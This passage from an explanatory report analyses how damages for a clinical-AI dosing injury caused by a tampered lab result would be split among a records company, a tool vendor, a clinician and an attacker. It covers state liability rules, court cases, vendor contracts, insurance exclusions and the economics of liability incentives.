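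Joint and several liability lets the patient collect the whole $2,000,000 from any one of the three. The patient would probably choose the hospital, which is liable for its employed physician and is likely to have money. The hospital could then seek contribution, a payment from the other wrongdoers toward their shares. If the court spreads the attacker's share in proportion to fault, the three pay $1,000,000, $600,000 and $400,000, as before. The result differs if the records company also can't pay, because the vendor and the hospital then have to cover its share too, bringing their payments to $1,200,000 and $800,000.

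The American Law Institute proposed in section 14 of its 2000 restatement on apportionment that a party liable for failing to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong should also be liable for the wrongdoer's share. A records company that left a default password on an administrator's account fits this description well. It could owe its own 25% plus the attacker's 50%, or $1,500,000, while the vendor and the clinician would still owe $300,000 and $200,000 in a state that otherwise uses several liability.

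How much the vendor may owe under section 14 depends on why the jury blamed it. If the jury blamed it for failing to check signatures, a protection against tampering, the vendor could also be liable for the attacker's $1,000,000, though the patient can collect that money only once. If the jury blamed it for omitting a trend check, which mainly catches accidents, the vendor has a good argument for paying only $300,000.

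In the EU, the vendor of a defective tool owes the patient the full $2,000,000, because an outsider's act does not reduce its liability. Under Article 12 of the product liability directive, the maker of a defective feed would be jointly and severally liable with the vendor, and whichever one pays can normally seek reimbursement from the other. However, a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree by contract not to seek reimbursement from that company, and must then bear the loss itself.

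The table assumes that everyone except the attacker can pay.

| Rule | Records company | Vendor | Clinician | Loss left with the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability, attacker counted | $500,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Several liability, attacker left out | $1,000,000 | $600,000 | $400,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several liability | Up to $2,000,000 | Up to $2,000,000 | Up to $2,000,000 | $0 |
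| Restatement section 14 | Up to $1,500,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| EU directive, if the tool is defective | Up to $2,000,000 if its feed is also a defective product | Up to $2,000,000 | Nothing under the directive | $0 |

The unit-error variant has no attacker, so if the same three parties were at fault in the same proportions, they would owe the whole $2,000,000 under every American rule. In a state that assigns an attacker a share of the fault, a patient could therefore recover twice as much for a technician's mistake as for a crime that caused the same overdose and bleed.

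### Which states follow which rule

Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a law firm's chart last updated in June 2026, lists seven states that keep pure joint and several liability. Two are in New England (Massachusetts and Rhode Island), and the other five are farther south (Virginia, Maryland, Delaware, North Carolina and Alabama). It lists fourteen that use pure several liability: Florida, Georgia, Tennessee, Kentucky and Arkansas in the South; Michigan, Indiana and Kansas in the Midwest; Wyoming, Utah, Arizona and Alaska in the West; and Vermont and Connecticut in New England. It classes the other 29 as modified, which usually means that a defendant owes the whole award only above a certain share of fault or only for certain losses.

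The "modified" label is of limited use because the states it covers differ so much. Colorado and Idaho are counted as modified even though they mostly apply several liability. In Iowa, only a defendant with at least 50% of the fault can owe more than its share, and then only for economic losses such as medical bills. In Illinois, a defendant generally can owe the whole award if it has at least 25% of the fault, which is the share the jury gave the records company.

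California makes defendants in negligence cases jointly liable for economic losses but only severally liable for pain and other non-economic losses. Suppose $1,500,000 of the patient's loss is economic and $500,000 is for pain. The records company could owe

$1,500,000 + 25% × $500,000 = $1,625,000

The patient would recover all of the economic loss and, if the jury counts the attacker, half of the award for pain. That leaves the patient $250,000 short. (Many states also cap some malpractice damages, which these figures ignore.)

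Details can change who pays even among the states with pure rules. Alabama generally doesn't allow contribution, though Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer note an exception for some malpractice cases. A hospital that paid the full $2,000,000 there could be unable to recover anything from the records company without an indemnity agreement. Arkansas normally uses several liability but can make a defendant with more than 10% of the fault pay extra when another defendant is insolvent. The clinician's share is exactly 10%, so it doesn't exceed that threshold.

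### Whether the attacker's share counts

In several-liability states, how much the patient can recover often depends most on whether the jury may assign fault to the criminal. Indiana's highest court allowed this in a case about a motel guest murdered by a former employee. The jury assigned 97% of the fault to the killer and 2% to the motel's owner. If a jury assigned the records company 2% of the fault in the altered-result case, the company would owe $40,000.

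The guest's family argued that a business should not be able to reduce its liability by blaming the crime it had a duty to guard against. An Indiana appeals court had accepted that argument and adopted section 14, according to Case Clips (2012), a publication of the state's courts. The state supreme court disagreed, for reasons reproduced in Case Clips' *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (2013). Indiana's statute defines fault to include intentional acts and requires juries to consider everyone who contributed to the injury, whether or not the plaintiff could have sued them. Indiana also bars contribution, so the judges thought it would be incongruous to make the owner pay the killer's share with no right to recover it.

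Alaska, Idaho and North Dakota have similar rules. But Indiana's several-liability statute exempts medical malpractice, so the patient there might still recover the attacker's share from the physician or hospital, up to the state's malpractice cap. The claim against the records company would probably not qualify as malpractice, so the exemption would not cover it.

The Indiana opinion cites decisions from Kansas (1991), Florida (1997) and Tennessee (2004) in which courts also refused to compare a defendant's carelessness with a crime that it made foreseeable. But since 2023, Florida has required juries to consider the criminal's fault in many suits against property owners over crimes on their premises. That statute doesn't mention companies that handle data, so the patient could still argue that the older rule applies to the records company. Tennessee passed a several-liability statute in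 2013, which the American Tort Reform Association's *Joint and Several Liability* describes as codifying existing law.

In New York, juries leave out the share of fault of a wrongdoer who is not in the lawsuit if the injured person proves that diligent efforts could not bring the wrongdoer before the court. A patient who tried hard to identify the intruder would have a good chance of meeting that test.

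If a jury counts the attacker when dividing fault, it will put most of the blame on the person who tried to hurt a patient, so the worse the crime, the less the records company pays for making it easy. Section 14 avoids that result and places the risk of an attacker who can't pay on the party whose job was to keep attackers out. The argument for counting the attacker is that a careless company shouldn't pay for a deliberate crime that was mostly someone else's doing.

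### The World Trade Center bombing

In February 1993, terrorists set off a van bomb in the public part of the World Trade Center's underground garage, killing six people. The building's owner, the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, had received reports years earlier that described this kind of attack and recommended closing the garage to the public or controlling who entered. It kept the garage open to the public. In 2005, a jury assigned 68% of the fault to the Port Authority and 32% to the terrorists.

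The percentages mattered because in New York a defendant with 50% or less of the fault pays only its own share of non-economic losses. At 68%, the Port Authority lost that protection. A state appeals court upheld the division in *Nash v. Port Authority* (2008). The court accepted that the bombers' conduct was morally far worse but held that a jury must also consider how much each party contributed to the harm. It thought negligence could be more blameworthy when it directly and foreseeably made a terrible crime easier.

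They distinguished two subway cases that involved brief lapses by junior employees. In one, a clerk had fallen asleep and failed to call for help during an assault. In the other, a driver was going too fast to stop when someone pushed a passenger in front of the train. The Port Authority's senior managers, by contrast, had considered the danger and rejected the recommended precautions.

The same distinction could affect the records company's share. A jury might assign it 25% if an employee forgot to change a password during a busy week. A 60% share would be easier to defend on appeal if consultants had twice warned the company's managers that an intruder could change laboratory results, and the managers had decided that fixing the weakness cost too much.

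Sebok (2008), in *A New York Appeals Court Allows Victims ... to Recover Massive Damages*, estimated that the ruling could cost up to $100 million for 55 victims or their families. The state's highest court eliminated most of that liability in *Matter of World Trade Ctr. Bombing Litig* (2011), when it reversed an $824,100 award to another victim, Antonio Ruiz, and held that governmental immunity protected the Port Authority's security decisions. The evidence of danger was also more mixed than the jury's 68% figure suggests. In 1991, a consultant had rated the garage's vulnerability at seven on a scale that went up to 350.

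Linda Nash, who had suffered a traumatic brain injury, fared better. In *Nash v Port Auth. of N.Y. & N.J* (2015), the New York Appellate Division restored her $5.2 million award because the Port Authority had not asked the highest court to review the judgment in her favor.

The 2011 reversal limits *Nash* as a precedent, but the court reversed because of immunity and did not reject the idea that a careless party can bear more fault than a criminal. A private records company has no governmental immunity, though a public hospital might.

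### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A car crash led to the best-known recent division of fault between a user and an automated product. On April 25, 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour while using Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system. The crash killed Naibel Benavides and severely injured her boyfriend. McGee settled with the plaintiffs, who went to trial against Tesla.

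Tesla blamed McGee, as a dosing-tool vendor would blame the physician. Exlitem's *Jury Awards 329m in Fatal Florida Crash* reports that the company described Autopilot as a "driver-assist" feature and told the jury that it warns every owner to stay alert. In August 2025, the jury found the car defective anyway and assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish. Florida uses several liability, so Tesla owed

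33% × $129 million + $200 million = about $243 million

Under joint and several liability, it could have owed the whole $129 million in compensation.

Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that the victims were bystanders. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would have recovered nothing from Tesla. The patient in the altered-result case is like the bystanders, because somebody else was using the product. The plaintiffs' design claims were that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. A patient could similarly argue that the dosing tool made it too easy to approve a dose without looking at the earlier result.

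In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's appeal was pending that summer. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), Washington Legal Foundation argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages, since the jury had found McGee mainly responsible.

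*Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) describes the business groups' brief, which matters more for medical AI. The brief asks the court to reject a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features." A ruling on that ground would help a vendor whose competitors also sell dosing tools without trend checks.

### Treating the physician, hospital and vendor as one enterprise

Dividing fault requires working out what each party did wrong. In 2022, Benny Chan proposed an alternative in *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems*. Courts would treat the physician, the hospital and the manufacturer of a clinical AI system as a single enterprise and hold it strictly liable for the patient's injury. In 2014, David Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown, had suggested a similar approach for the companies behind driverless cars.

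The patient would have to prove that the AI-assisted care caused the injury, but not which member of the enterprise was careless. The members would then divide the cost among themselves. If they split it equally, the physician, the hospital and the vendor would each pay about $667,000. If the hospital also covered its employed physician's third, it would pay about $1,333,000.

Shared liability would help the patient most in the poisoned-model variant, because the patient would not need to retrain the model or find out whether the vendor could have detected the planted records. Chan also argues that it would give all the parties who share it a strong reason to take care, and that it reflects how several parties contribute to one clinical AI decision.

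The proposal works poorly in the altered-result case. The records company is more at fault than the vendor or the clinician, but it is not one of the enterprise's three members. The members would have to pay first and then sue the company, and a contractual liability cap could stop the hospital from recovering much. A court could add data custodians to the enterprise, but it would then have to decide whether to include the cloud provider and the curator of a public dataset.

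Another objection is that these parties are not really one business. Courts have usually applied the common-enterprise idea to companies with shared ownership or management, whereas a hospital and a vendor negotiate against each other. A physician who had no reason to doubt the 1.0 would also become strictly liable, a large departure from malpractice law. An equal split could also weaken the incentive to be careful, because a vendor that spent heavily on input checks would pay the same third as one that spent nothing. Dividing the cost by fault would restore that incentive, but the members would then have to settle among themselves the dispute over fault that the proposal spares the patient.

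### What vendor contracts contain

A contract between a hospital and a vendor generally doesn't bind the patient, who never signed it, but it can determine who ultimately pays. A party can use a disclaimer to deny responsibility for certain results. A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other, and an indemnity clause requires one party to cover the other's liability.

Clinicians have complained about these terms for years. In a 2009 *JAMA* article, Ross Koppel and David Kreda criticized "hold harmless" clauses in health care software contracts, which shifted liability to doctors and hospitals even when they had followed the vendor's instructions. Silvertooth (2026), in *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor*, finds the same pattern in AI products and quotes typical wording: "User assumes full responsibility for all clinical decisions." Silvertooth, a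 psychiatrist who has served on Texas Medical Board review panels, thinks such wording can hurt physicians because they agreed to it in writing.

It probably wouldn't change the standard of care, which depends on what competent physicians do. But *Sampson*, the heart-screening case, shows that such wording can help a developer argue that it owed the patient no duty.

There is little systematic evidence on medical AI contracts. TermScout, a company that rates contracts, reported in 2025 that 88% of AI vendors limited their own liability, but its sample was not specific to health care. *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes more varied terms but includes no survey data. Vendors typically try to disclaim responsibility for outputs that result from a customer's inputs. Hospitals negotiate for higher liability caps, sometimes called supercaps, on claims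 involving patient harm. Some contracts divide responsibility according to whether the vendor's model or the customer's data caused the error.

The exact wording of an indemnity clause can determine who pays when data is corrupted. In a sample clause from ArentFox Schiff, the customer indemnifies the vendor for claims "directly and solely" arising from customer inputs, or from customer data that violates the law or other people's rights. In the altered-result case, the hospital could argue that the injury did not arise solely from its data, because the tool also lacked a trend check. Without the word "solely," the hospital might have to reimburse the vendor.

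Another sample clause makes the vendor liable for outputs that miss an agreed accuracy standard. This would help the hospital in the poisoned-model variant. It would help much less with the altered result, because the full dose was accurate for the creatinine of 1.0 that the tool received. A hospital worried about tampering would need a separate promise from the vendor that the tool verifies where its inputs come from.

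Suppose the hospital has agreed to indemnify the vendor for any claim involving customer data, and its contract with the records company caps recovery at one year's fees, $150,000. In a state with joint and several liability, the patient collects the full $2,000,000 from the hospital. Seeking contribution from the vendor would be pointless, because the hospital would have to pay the money back. If the cap also covers contribution claims, the records company pays only $150,000. The hospital is left with

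$2,000,000 − $150,000 = $1,850,000

That is 92.5% of the loss, even though the jury assigned its physician only 10% of the fault. The result could have been different if the patient had sued the records company directly, because the cap does not bind the patient.

The AMA's October 2026 framework objects to such indemnity clauses, which, as the example shows, can shift the cost to a hospital or physician who had little power to prevent the injury. But a vendor that cannot inspect a hospital's data feed has a fair reason to ask the hospital to cover losses caused by errors in it. If the hospital's technician entered the wrong conversion factor, an indemnity would place the cost on the party that made the mistake. The same clause would be hard to justify if the vendor had trained its model on poisoned records.

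Many buyers don't negotiate these terms. Medical Economics (2026) reports that many medical practices sign AI contracts without clear answers about what happens if a recommendation contributes to a clinical error. Large health systems have more bargaining power. Anderson, of the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that many of them are in "a standoff right now" with the leading AI companies over who will be responsible for AI agents.

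Courts also limit how far contracts can shift liability. Many American states require clear wording before they will enforce a clause that makes one party pay for another's negligence, and they generally refuse to enforce one that excuses deliberate harm. Even a valid indemnity is worth only what the company that gave it can pay, so ArentFox Schiff advises hospitals to require vendors to carry several kinds of insurance and to name the hospital as an additional insured.

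### What malpractice, cyber and general policies exclude

Malpractice insurance covers injuries caused by professional care, which normally includes a physician's careless approval of an AI recommendation, unless the insurer has added an exclusion. A common limit for American physicians is $1,000,000 per claim. That would cover the clinician's $400,000 share when the jury leaves the attacker out when dividing fault, but only half of the $2,000,000 that a patient could demand under joint and several liability.

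Malpractice policies usually exclude deliberate harm and liability that the insured took on by contract. A practice that has signed a vendor's indemnity clause may not expect the contract exclusion. Its insurer might pay for the physician's own negligence but refuse to cover the vendor's $600,000, because the practice would owe that money only under its agreement.

Cyber insurance typically pays for investigating an attack, restoring data, notifying the people affected and defending privacy claims. It could cover the $300,000 the hospital spent rechecking other patients' results. But many cyber policies exclude bodily injury, so they would not pay damages for the bleed.

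General liability insurance covers bodily injury, but insurers often exclude professional services from policies sold to hospitals and technology companies. The standard American form also excludes damages from corrupted electronic data. That exclusion has an exception for bodily injury liability, which would help in the altered-result case, but an insurer can remove the exception with an endorsement (an amendment to the policy).

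The records company could therefore carry both cyber and general liability insurance and still have no cover for the $1,000,000 it owes. Insurance for technology companies' professional errors might cover it, but some of those policies exclude bodily injury too. The company can ask its insurer to add the missing cover, probably at a higher price. Without that cover, the patient may win a judgment that the company cannot pay.

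### AI exclusions and war exclusions

In January 2026, exclusions for generative AI became available in the standard general liability forms that Verisk, an insurance data company, supplies to many American insurers. Insurers can choose whether to use them. One exclusion removes cover for bodily injury arising out of generative AI, which the form defines as a model trained on data that can create content or responses. A chatbot clearly fits that definition. A dosing model might too, if a court considers an output such as "full dose" to be a response. A program that only applies fixed dosing rules should not.

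W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted a broader exclusion for some professional and management liability policies that applies to almost any use of AI. Courts often read the phrase "arising out of" broadly, so an insurer could invoke an AI exclusion even if the real failure was a default password on the data feed. The records company would answer that its feed contains no AI and that the false 1.0 would have been dangerous even if a physician had calculated the dose by hand.

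War exclusions matter if a government was behind the attack. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion in losses from NotPetya, malicious software that the United States attributed to Russia's military. Its property insurers relied on an exclusion for hostile or warlike action. In 2023, a New Jersey appeals court held that the exclusion didn't apply to a cyberattack on a company that had no part in any armed conflict, and Merck later settled with the remaining insurers.

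Insurers have since written exclusions aimed at cyberattacks. From March 2023, Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, required its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function. Changing one patient's creatinine result would not meet that description, even if a foreign agent did it. An attack that altered results in hospitals across a country might, and many injured patients could then seek compensation from companies with no insurance cover for the attack.

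### Doctronic's malpractice cover

Some insurers will cover medical AI directly. Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions in Utah, has obtained malpractice insurance, according to Tanner. Utah was also considering shared liability. Anderson thinks the policy may be a sign that technology companies will accept part of the responsibility as their products act more independently.

Doctronic has a stronger reason to buy this cover than the dosing-tool vendor. When its software renews a prescription without a physician's approval, the company can't easily claim that a clinician made the final decision. The program's narrow scope also makes its risk easier for an insurer to estimate than the risk of a tool that sets new blood-thinner doses. A hospital that wanted a similar policy from the vendor would need to check that the policy covers injuries caused by tampered data, not only by software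 errors.

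## Whether liability makes developers verify inputs

The prospect of paying damages may also persuade companies to prevent injuries. Whether it persuades a vendor to check its tool's inputs depends mainly on how much of the loss the vendor expects to pay, which could be all of it or very little under the rules on dividing damages.

### When a check is worth its cost

Judge Learned Hand wrote the *Carroll Towing* opinion, so lawyers call its test the Hand formula. The formula compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm, but few precautions prevent all of the harm. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of the subject, gives a more exact version. A precaution is worth taking if

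x < (p − p′) × h

where x is its cost, p is the probability of an accident without it, p′ is the probability with it, and h is the harm.

Suppose a vendor can add an input check to its dosing tool for $400,000 a year. Without the check, there is a 50% chance each year that one of its customers' patients suffers a $2,000,000 injury. With it, the chance is 20%. The check prevents expected harm of

(50% − 20%) × $2,000,000 = $600,000 a year

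The check prevents $600,000 in injury losses and costs $400,000, so a careful vendor should adopt it. A vendor that expects to pay for the whole of any injury will do so, because the check saves it more than it costs. A vendor that expects to pay 15%, the share of fault the jury gave it in the altered-result case, saves only $90,000 and will skip the check if it cares only about money. The check pays for itself once the vendor expects to bear two-thirds of the loss.

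Even a vendor that is fully liable by law can expect to pay only 15% of the losses if only 15% of injured patients discover what happened, sue and win. The need to prove causation can reduce that share to zero. If an overdose causes only a third of the bleeds among patients who receive it, no patient can win on that figure alone, and the vendor pays nothing. Shavell notes that courts have sometimes used proportional liability instead, under which the vendor would pay each patient who bled a third of their loss.

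A vendor also has trouble predicting its share, because juries may assign fault with the consequences in mind. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites a study by Best and Donohue, which found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than half of the fault in states where doing so bars the victim from recovering anything.

### The cheapest cost avoider

In 1970, the law professor Guido Calabresi argued that liability should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider," the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost. Shavell points out that this assumes one party's precaution is enough. In the altered-result case, a digital signature works only if the laboratory signs the result and the vendor's tool checks the signature. The records company could separately reduce the risk by securing its feed.

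*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the economics of accidents to this kind of shared risk. If several parties can each reduce the harm, exempting one of them from liability gives that party a reason to spend too little on safety. The paper criticizes current law because the person who approves an AI system's final step is exposed to liability, while the designer of the component that caused the error often is not. It also says that no jurisdiction has deliberately allocated liability for failures in each layer of these systems. A 2026 Colorado law does divide fault between AI developers and the organizations that use their systems, but only in discrimination suits, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*.

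Judges can accept Calabresi's principle and still disagree about which party should be liable under it. Sharkey describes *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), in which the US Supreme Court considered whether makers of equipment such as pumps and turbines had a duty to warn when asbestos parts added later made the equipment dangerous. Six justices held that they did, because the equipment makers were often better placed to know the danger of the combined product. The three dissenters thought that the makers of the parts understood the risk best. Judges could disagree in the same way about a dispute between the vendor and the records company, because the vendor knows what a false creatinine result can do to a patient and the records company knows how an intruder could change one.

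### Strict liability, negligence and companies that cannot pay

In Shavell's basic model, strict liability and negligence both lead companies to take the right amount of care. Under strict liability, a vendor with the check spends $400,000 on it and expects to pay another $400,000 for the injuries that still occur (20% of $2,000,000). The total of $800,000 is less than the $1,000,000 it would expect to pay without the check, so it adopts the check. It also adopts the check under negligence, because doing so counts as reasonable care. It then owes nothing for the remaining injuries and pays only the $400,000 for the check.

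Under strict liability, courts have to measure only the harm, while under negligence they must also work out what the vendor should have done and what it did. Some precautions are hard for a court to observe, such as how thoroughly the engineers looked for planted records, but strict liability still gives the vendor a reason to take them. It also makes the vendor pay for the $400,000 of harm that remains after the check. Under negligence, a vendor that ran the check doesn't pay for that harm, so it may price the tool too low and sell it to hospitals where the risks exceed the benefits. American design-defect law is nominally strict, but in most states its risk-benefit test makes it resemble negligence.

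The result changes if the vendor can't pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who faces liability of $100,000 and will treat it as a liability of $30,000. Suppose a start-up has $1,000,000 available for claims. Under strict liability, the check saves it

(50% − 20%) × $1,000,000 = $300,000

which is less than the check costs, so the start-up skips it. Under negligence, adopting the check frees the start-up from liability altogether and saves it 50% of $1,000,000, or $500,000, so it adopts the check. This is why Shavell finds that the problem is less severe under negligence.

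That advantage depends on which injuries the start-up would have to pay for. The $500,000 figure assumes that a start-up without the check pays for every injury, including those the check would have missed. In a real lawsuit, the patient must show that the check would have prevented the injury. If courts could always tell whether it would have, the start-up would be liable for only 30 of the 50 percentage points of risk. Its saving from the check would fall back to $300,000, and it would skip the check under negligence too.

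### Insurers as inspectors

Insurance could give a company with few assets a better reason to add the check if the insurer charged less for a tool that had one. But such a company has little reason to buy full insurance. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who insured against a $100,000 liability would spend seven-tenths of the premium covering losses that would otherwise fall on the victim.

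Legislatures can require companies to carry liability insurance, as the AMA wants for AI developers. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2005) concludes that this tends to make companies more careful when insurers can observe their precautions, and less careful when insurers can't. The requirement may also keep some companies with few assets out of the market. An insurer could easily test whether a dosing tool rejects an unsigned result, but would have more difficulty judging whether the vendor had searched its training data thoroughly.

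Insurers do not yet seem to price AI risks closely. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most insurance exposure to AI agents comes from ordinary policies that don't mention it or include it in the premium. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Trout works for a company that insures AI and has an interest in a larger market. The report recommends that insurers base prices partly on a system's safeguards and test results, which would reward vendors for verifying inputs.

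In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 threats to AI systems, including prompt injection, with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They argue that systems combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out need technical controls before insurance makes sense. Their study records what insurers publicly say they cover, but doesn't measure what insurers pay or whether insured developers become more careful.

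### Could hospitals pay for the check?

An economist might object that the vendor's share of the loss shouldn't matter. With a 15% share, the vendor saves $90,000 from a $400,000 check and needs another $310,000 to break even. If the hospitals bear the other 85% of the loss, the check saves them $510,000, so they could pay the vendor the $310,000 and still come out ahead. For a vendor with 200 hospital customers, that would be $1,550 each. The economist Ronald Coase made the general argument in 1960 that when transaction costs are low, the parties will agree on the efficient precaution whoever is liable.

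The argument fails if much of the loss falls on someone who isn't part of the bargain. In a state that counts the attacker's share, the records company, the vendor and the clinician together pay only half of the damages in the altered-result case, and the patient bears the rest. If every injury followed that pattern, the check would save all three of them combined

50% × $600,000 = $300,000

No contract among the parties would make a $400,000 check profitable. If the state leaves the attacker out, they save the full $600,000 by checking and can bargain over how to divide the $200,000 gain.

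Even then, each hospital would prefer the others to pay, because a check built into a cloud-based tool protects every customer. Negotiation could also cost more than the contributions themselves, for example if each hospital spent $2,000 on legal work to agree to contribute $1,550.

In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell shows that liability is unnecessary when customers can see how risky each company's product is, because they will pay more for a safer one. If customers know only the average risk, no company can charge more for its own precautions, so without liability none takes any. A hospital can ask whether a tool checks signatures, but without testing it can't easily tell how many false results the check would catch or how often it would delay a correct dose.

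*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a similar problem mathematically. One company supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, which bear the cost of accidents and negotiate a fee with the supplier. The supplier's safety work benefits all of them, but the fees don't fully repay it, so the supplier may invest too little even when its customers would collectively gain by paying for more. The analysis is theoretical and uses no data from real companies. Hospitals also compete differently from the businesses in the model, for which the paper uses travel agencies as an example.

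Hospitals have some bargaining power. Michelle Mello told Stanford HAI in 2024 that many vendors were eager to sell, often in exchange for patient data, and that hospitals could use this to make developers accept a fair share of liability. A clause that raised the vendor's share from 15% to 70% would make the check worthwhile without payment for it, and the hospital wouldn't need to know how the check worked.

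### What happens to products after lawsuits

None of the studies described here directly tests whether liability makes AI developers verify inputs, and such studies are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from medical devices. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020 and compared product categories involved in mass lawsuits with other categories. While a lawsuit was active, the defendant was about 40% less likely to apply to the FDA to sell a new product in that category. Other companies selling the same type of device also became less likely to apply, by about half as much.

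The slowdown did not spread to other categories, and it ended about two years after the litigation did. The companies did not reduce their patenting. The devices they introduced during and after the lawsuits appeared safer, because deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the problems reported about them. Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients used each device, so they could not calculate true injury rates. But companies filed more patents for safety features during litigation, which also suggests that the devices became safer. A vendor sued over a missing input check might therefore respond with a safer tool, though only after someone had been hurt.

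Liability can also affect developers through their customers. Galasso and Luo found in earlier work that medical device patents fell in states that reduced doctors' malpractice risk, compared with states that did not. A likely reason is that doctors who might be sued are more willing to pay for equipment that prevents injuries. If so, the liability shield the AMA wants for physicians could reduce demand for dosing tools that verify their inputs, unless hospitals or vendors became liable instead.

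Evidence that malpractice pressure improves care is weak. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello et al., 2020) reviewed 37 studies. Of the 20 that examined deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link with liability risk and five found limited evidence of one. Malpractice premiums usually depend more on a doctor's specialty and location than on the quality of their care, so an insured doctor saves little by being more careful. A vendor that pays its own claims would have a stronger incentive to be careful.

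The type of liability rule may matter more than the total amount of liability. In *First Do No Harm?* (2008), Currie and MacLeod examined millions of US births between 1989 and 2001. Complications increased in states that capped damages for pain and similar losses. They decreased in states that limited joint and several liability, perhaps because doctors could no longer count on a wealthier hospital to pay for their mistakes. Limiting joint liability could likewise make a vendor more careful if it had expected hospitals to pay, but only if some solvent party still bears each share. If one share belongs to a criminal who cannot be made to pay, the patient bears that part of the loss.

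Research on data breaches covers who gets sued in more depth than what companies spend on security. Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti studied about 230 federal suits in *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* (2014). The odds of a lawsuit were 3.5 times higher when people had suffered financial harm, and six times lower when the company offered free credit monitoring. A company could therefore reduce its legal risk after a breach without making its systems harder to break into.

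Security improvements can also interfere with care. Choi, Johnson and Lehmann found in *Data Breach Remediation Efforts and Their Implications for Hospital Quality* (2019) that after a breach, patients with chest pain waited up to 2.7 minutes longer for an electrocardiogram. The death rate within 30 days of a heart attack rose by up to 0.36 percentage points. They suspected that new security measures, such as extra login steps, had slowed staff. The study doesn't prove that those measures caused the deaths, but a vendor should measure both the delays an input check causes and the errors it catches.

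### How liability can backfire

Doctors practice defensive medicine when they order tests or treatments mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) found that hospital spending on elderly heart patients fell by 5% to 9% in states that directly limited malpractice liability, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. A physician worried about altered results might repeat the creatinine test before every full dose. That would delay the drug, and the intruder could change the second result too if it came through the same feed.

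Vendors can protect themselves by changing their contracts instead of their products. In the worked example, expected injuries without the check cost $1,000,000 a year, of which the vendor bears 15%, or $150,000. Suppose a lawyer charges $20,000 for a new disclaimer that cuts the vendor's share to 5%. The disclaimer saves the vendor $100,000 a year, while the $400,000 check would save it $90,000. The disclaimer does not make patients safer, which is a good argument for limiting how far such terms can shift liability.

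Liability can also discourage a vendor from keeping useful records. Mello told Stanford HAI that a poorly performing, opaque model may attract fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to understand, because lawyers struggle to prove that the opaque model caused an injury. A log of the false creatinine result would help the patient's case, so a vendor concerned only with lawsuits might not keep one. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that missing evidence "is not neutral" when the developer or user of the system controlled the logging. If courts held gaps in the record against whoever could have prevented them, as the EU's presumptions partly do, vendors would be safer keeping logs.

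Disclosing problems carries a similar risk. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA let makers of certain devices report malfunctions in summaries that it did not publish, and it received 5.8 million such reports. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits became more likely as public reports accumulated, but not as unpublished ones did. They saw no sign that companies commonly used the program to conceal serious injuries. Even so, a vendor that knows public reports attract lawsuits has a reason to say little about a weakness in its tool. Trout and colleagues recommend a voluntary, anonymous database of AI incidents, modeled on one that NASA runs for aviation.

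A company may delay fixing a product while a lawsuit is active. People in the device industry told Galasso and Luo that companies worry a redesign will be used as evidence that the old design was defective. Some states limit the use of such evidence. The average mass lawsuit in their study lasted about seven years, so a developer that waited for a case to end could leave a dosing tool running without a trend check for years. Musser and colleagues write that developers may also leave AI systems online with known vulnerabilities if they can't fully repair them.

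Finally, a supplier may stop selling to the medical market. After Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990, patients sued DuPont, the large chemical company that had supplied a material for the implants. Suppliers began to withdraw from the implant market, which brought them little revenue. In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) found that implant patents then fell by 36% relative to patents for other medical devices. They excluded jaw and breast implants, the products directly involved in the lawsuits, so the drop doesn't simply reflect those products' own problems.

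In 1998, Congress exempted most such suppliers from liability if they had not helped design or make the implant, and implant patents recovered gradually after four or five years. The curator of a free medical dataset is in a similar position to DuPont but has even less to gain, since it may earn nothing from the dosing tools that vendors train on its records. A company that supplies a general-purpose AI model to thousands of businesses might also decide that hospitals aren't worth the risk. The risk that suppliers will withdraw is a reason to protect those that take no part in designing a medical tool, but a much weaker reason to protect the vendor, which chose the tool's purpose and earns money from its use in hospitals.

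### Mandatory standards

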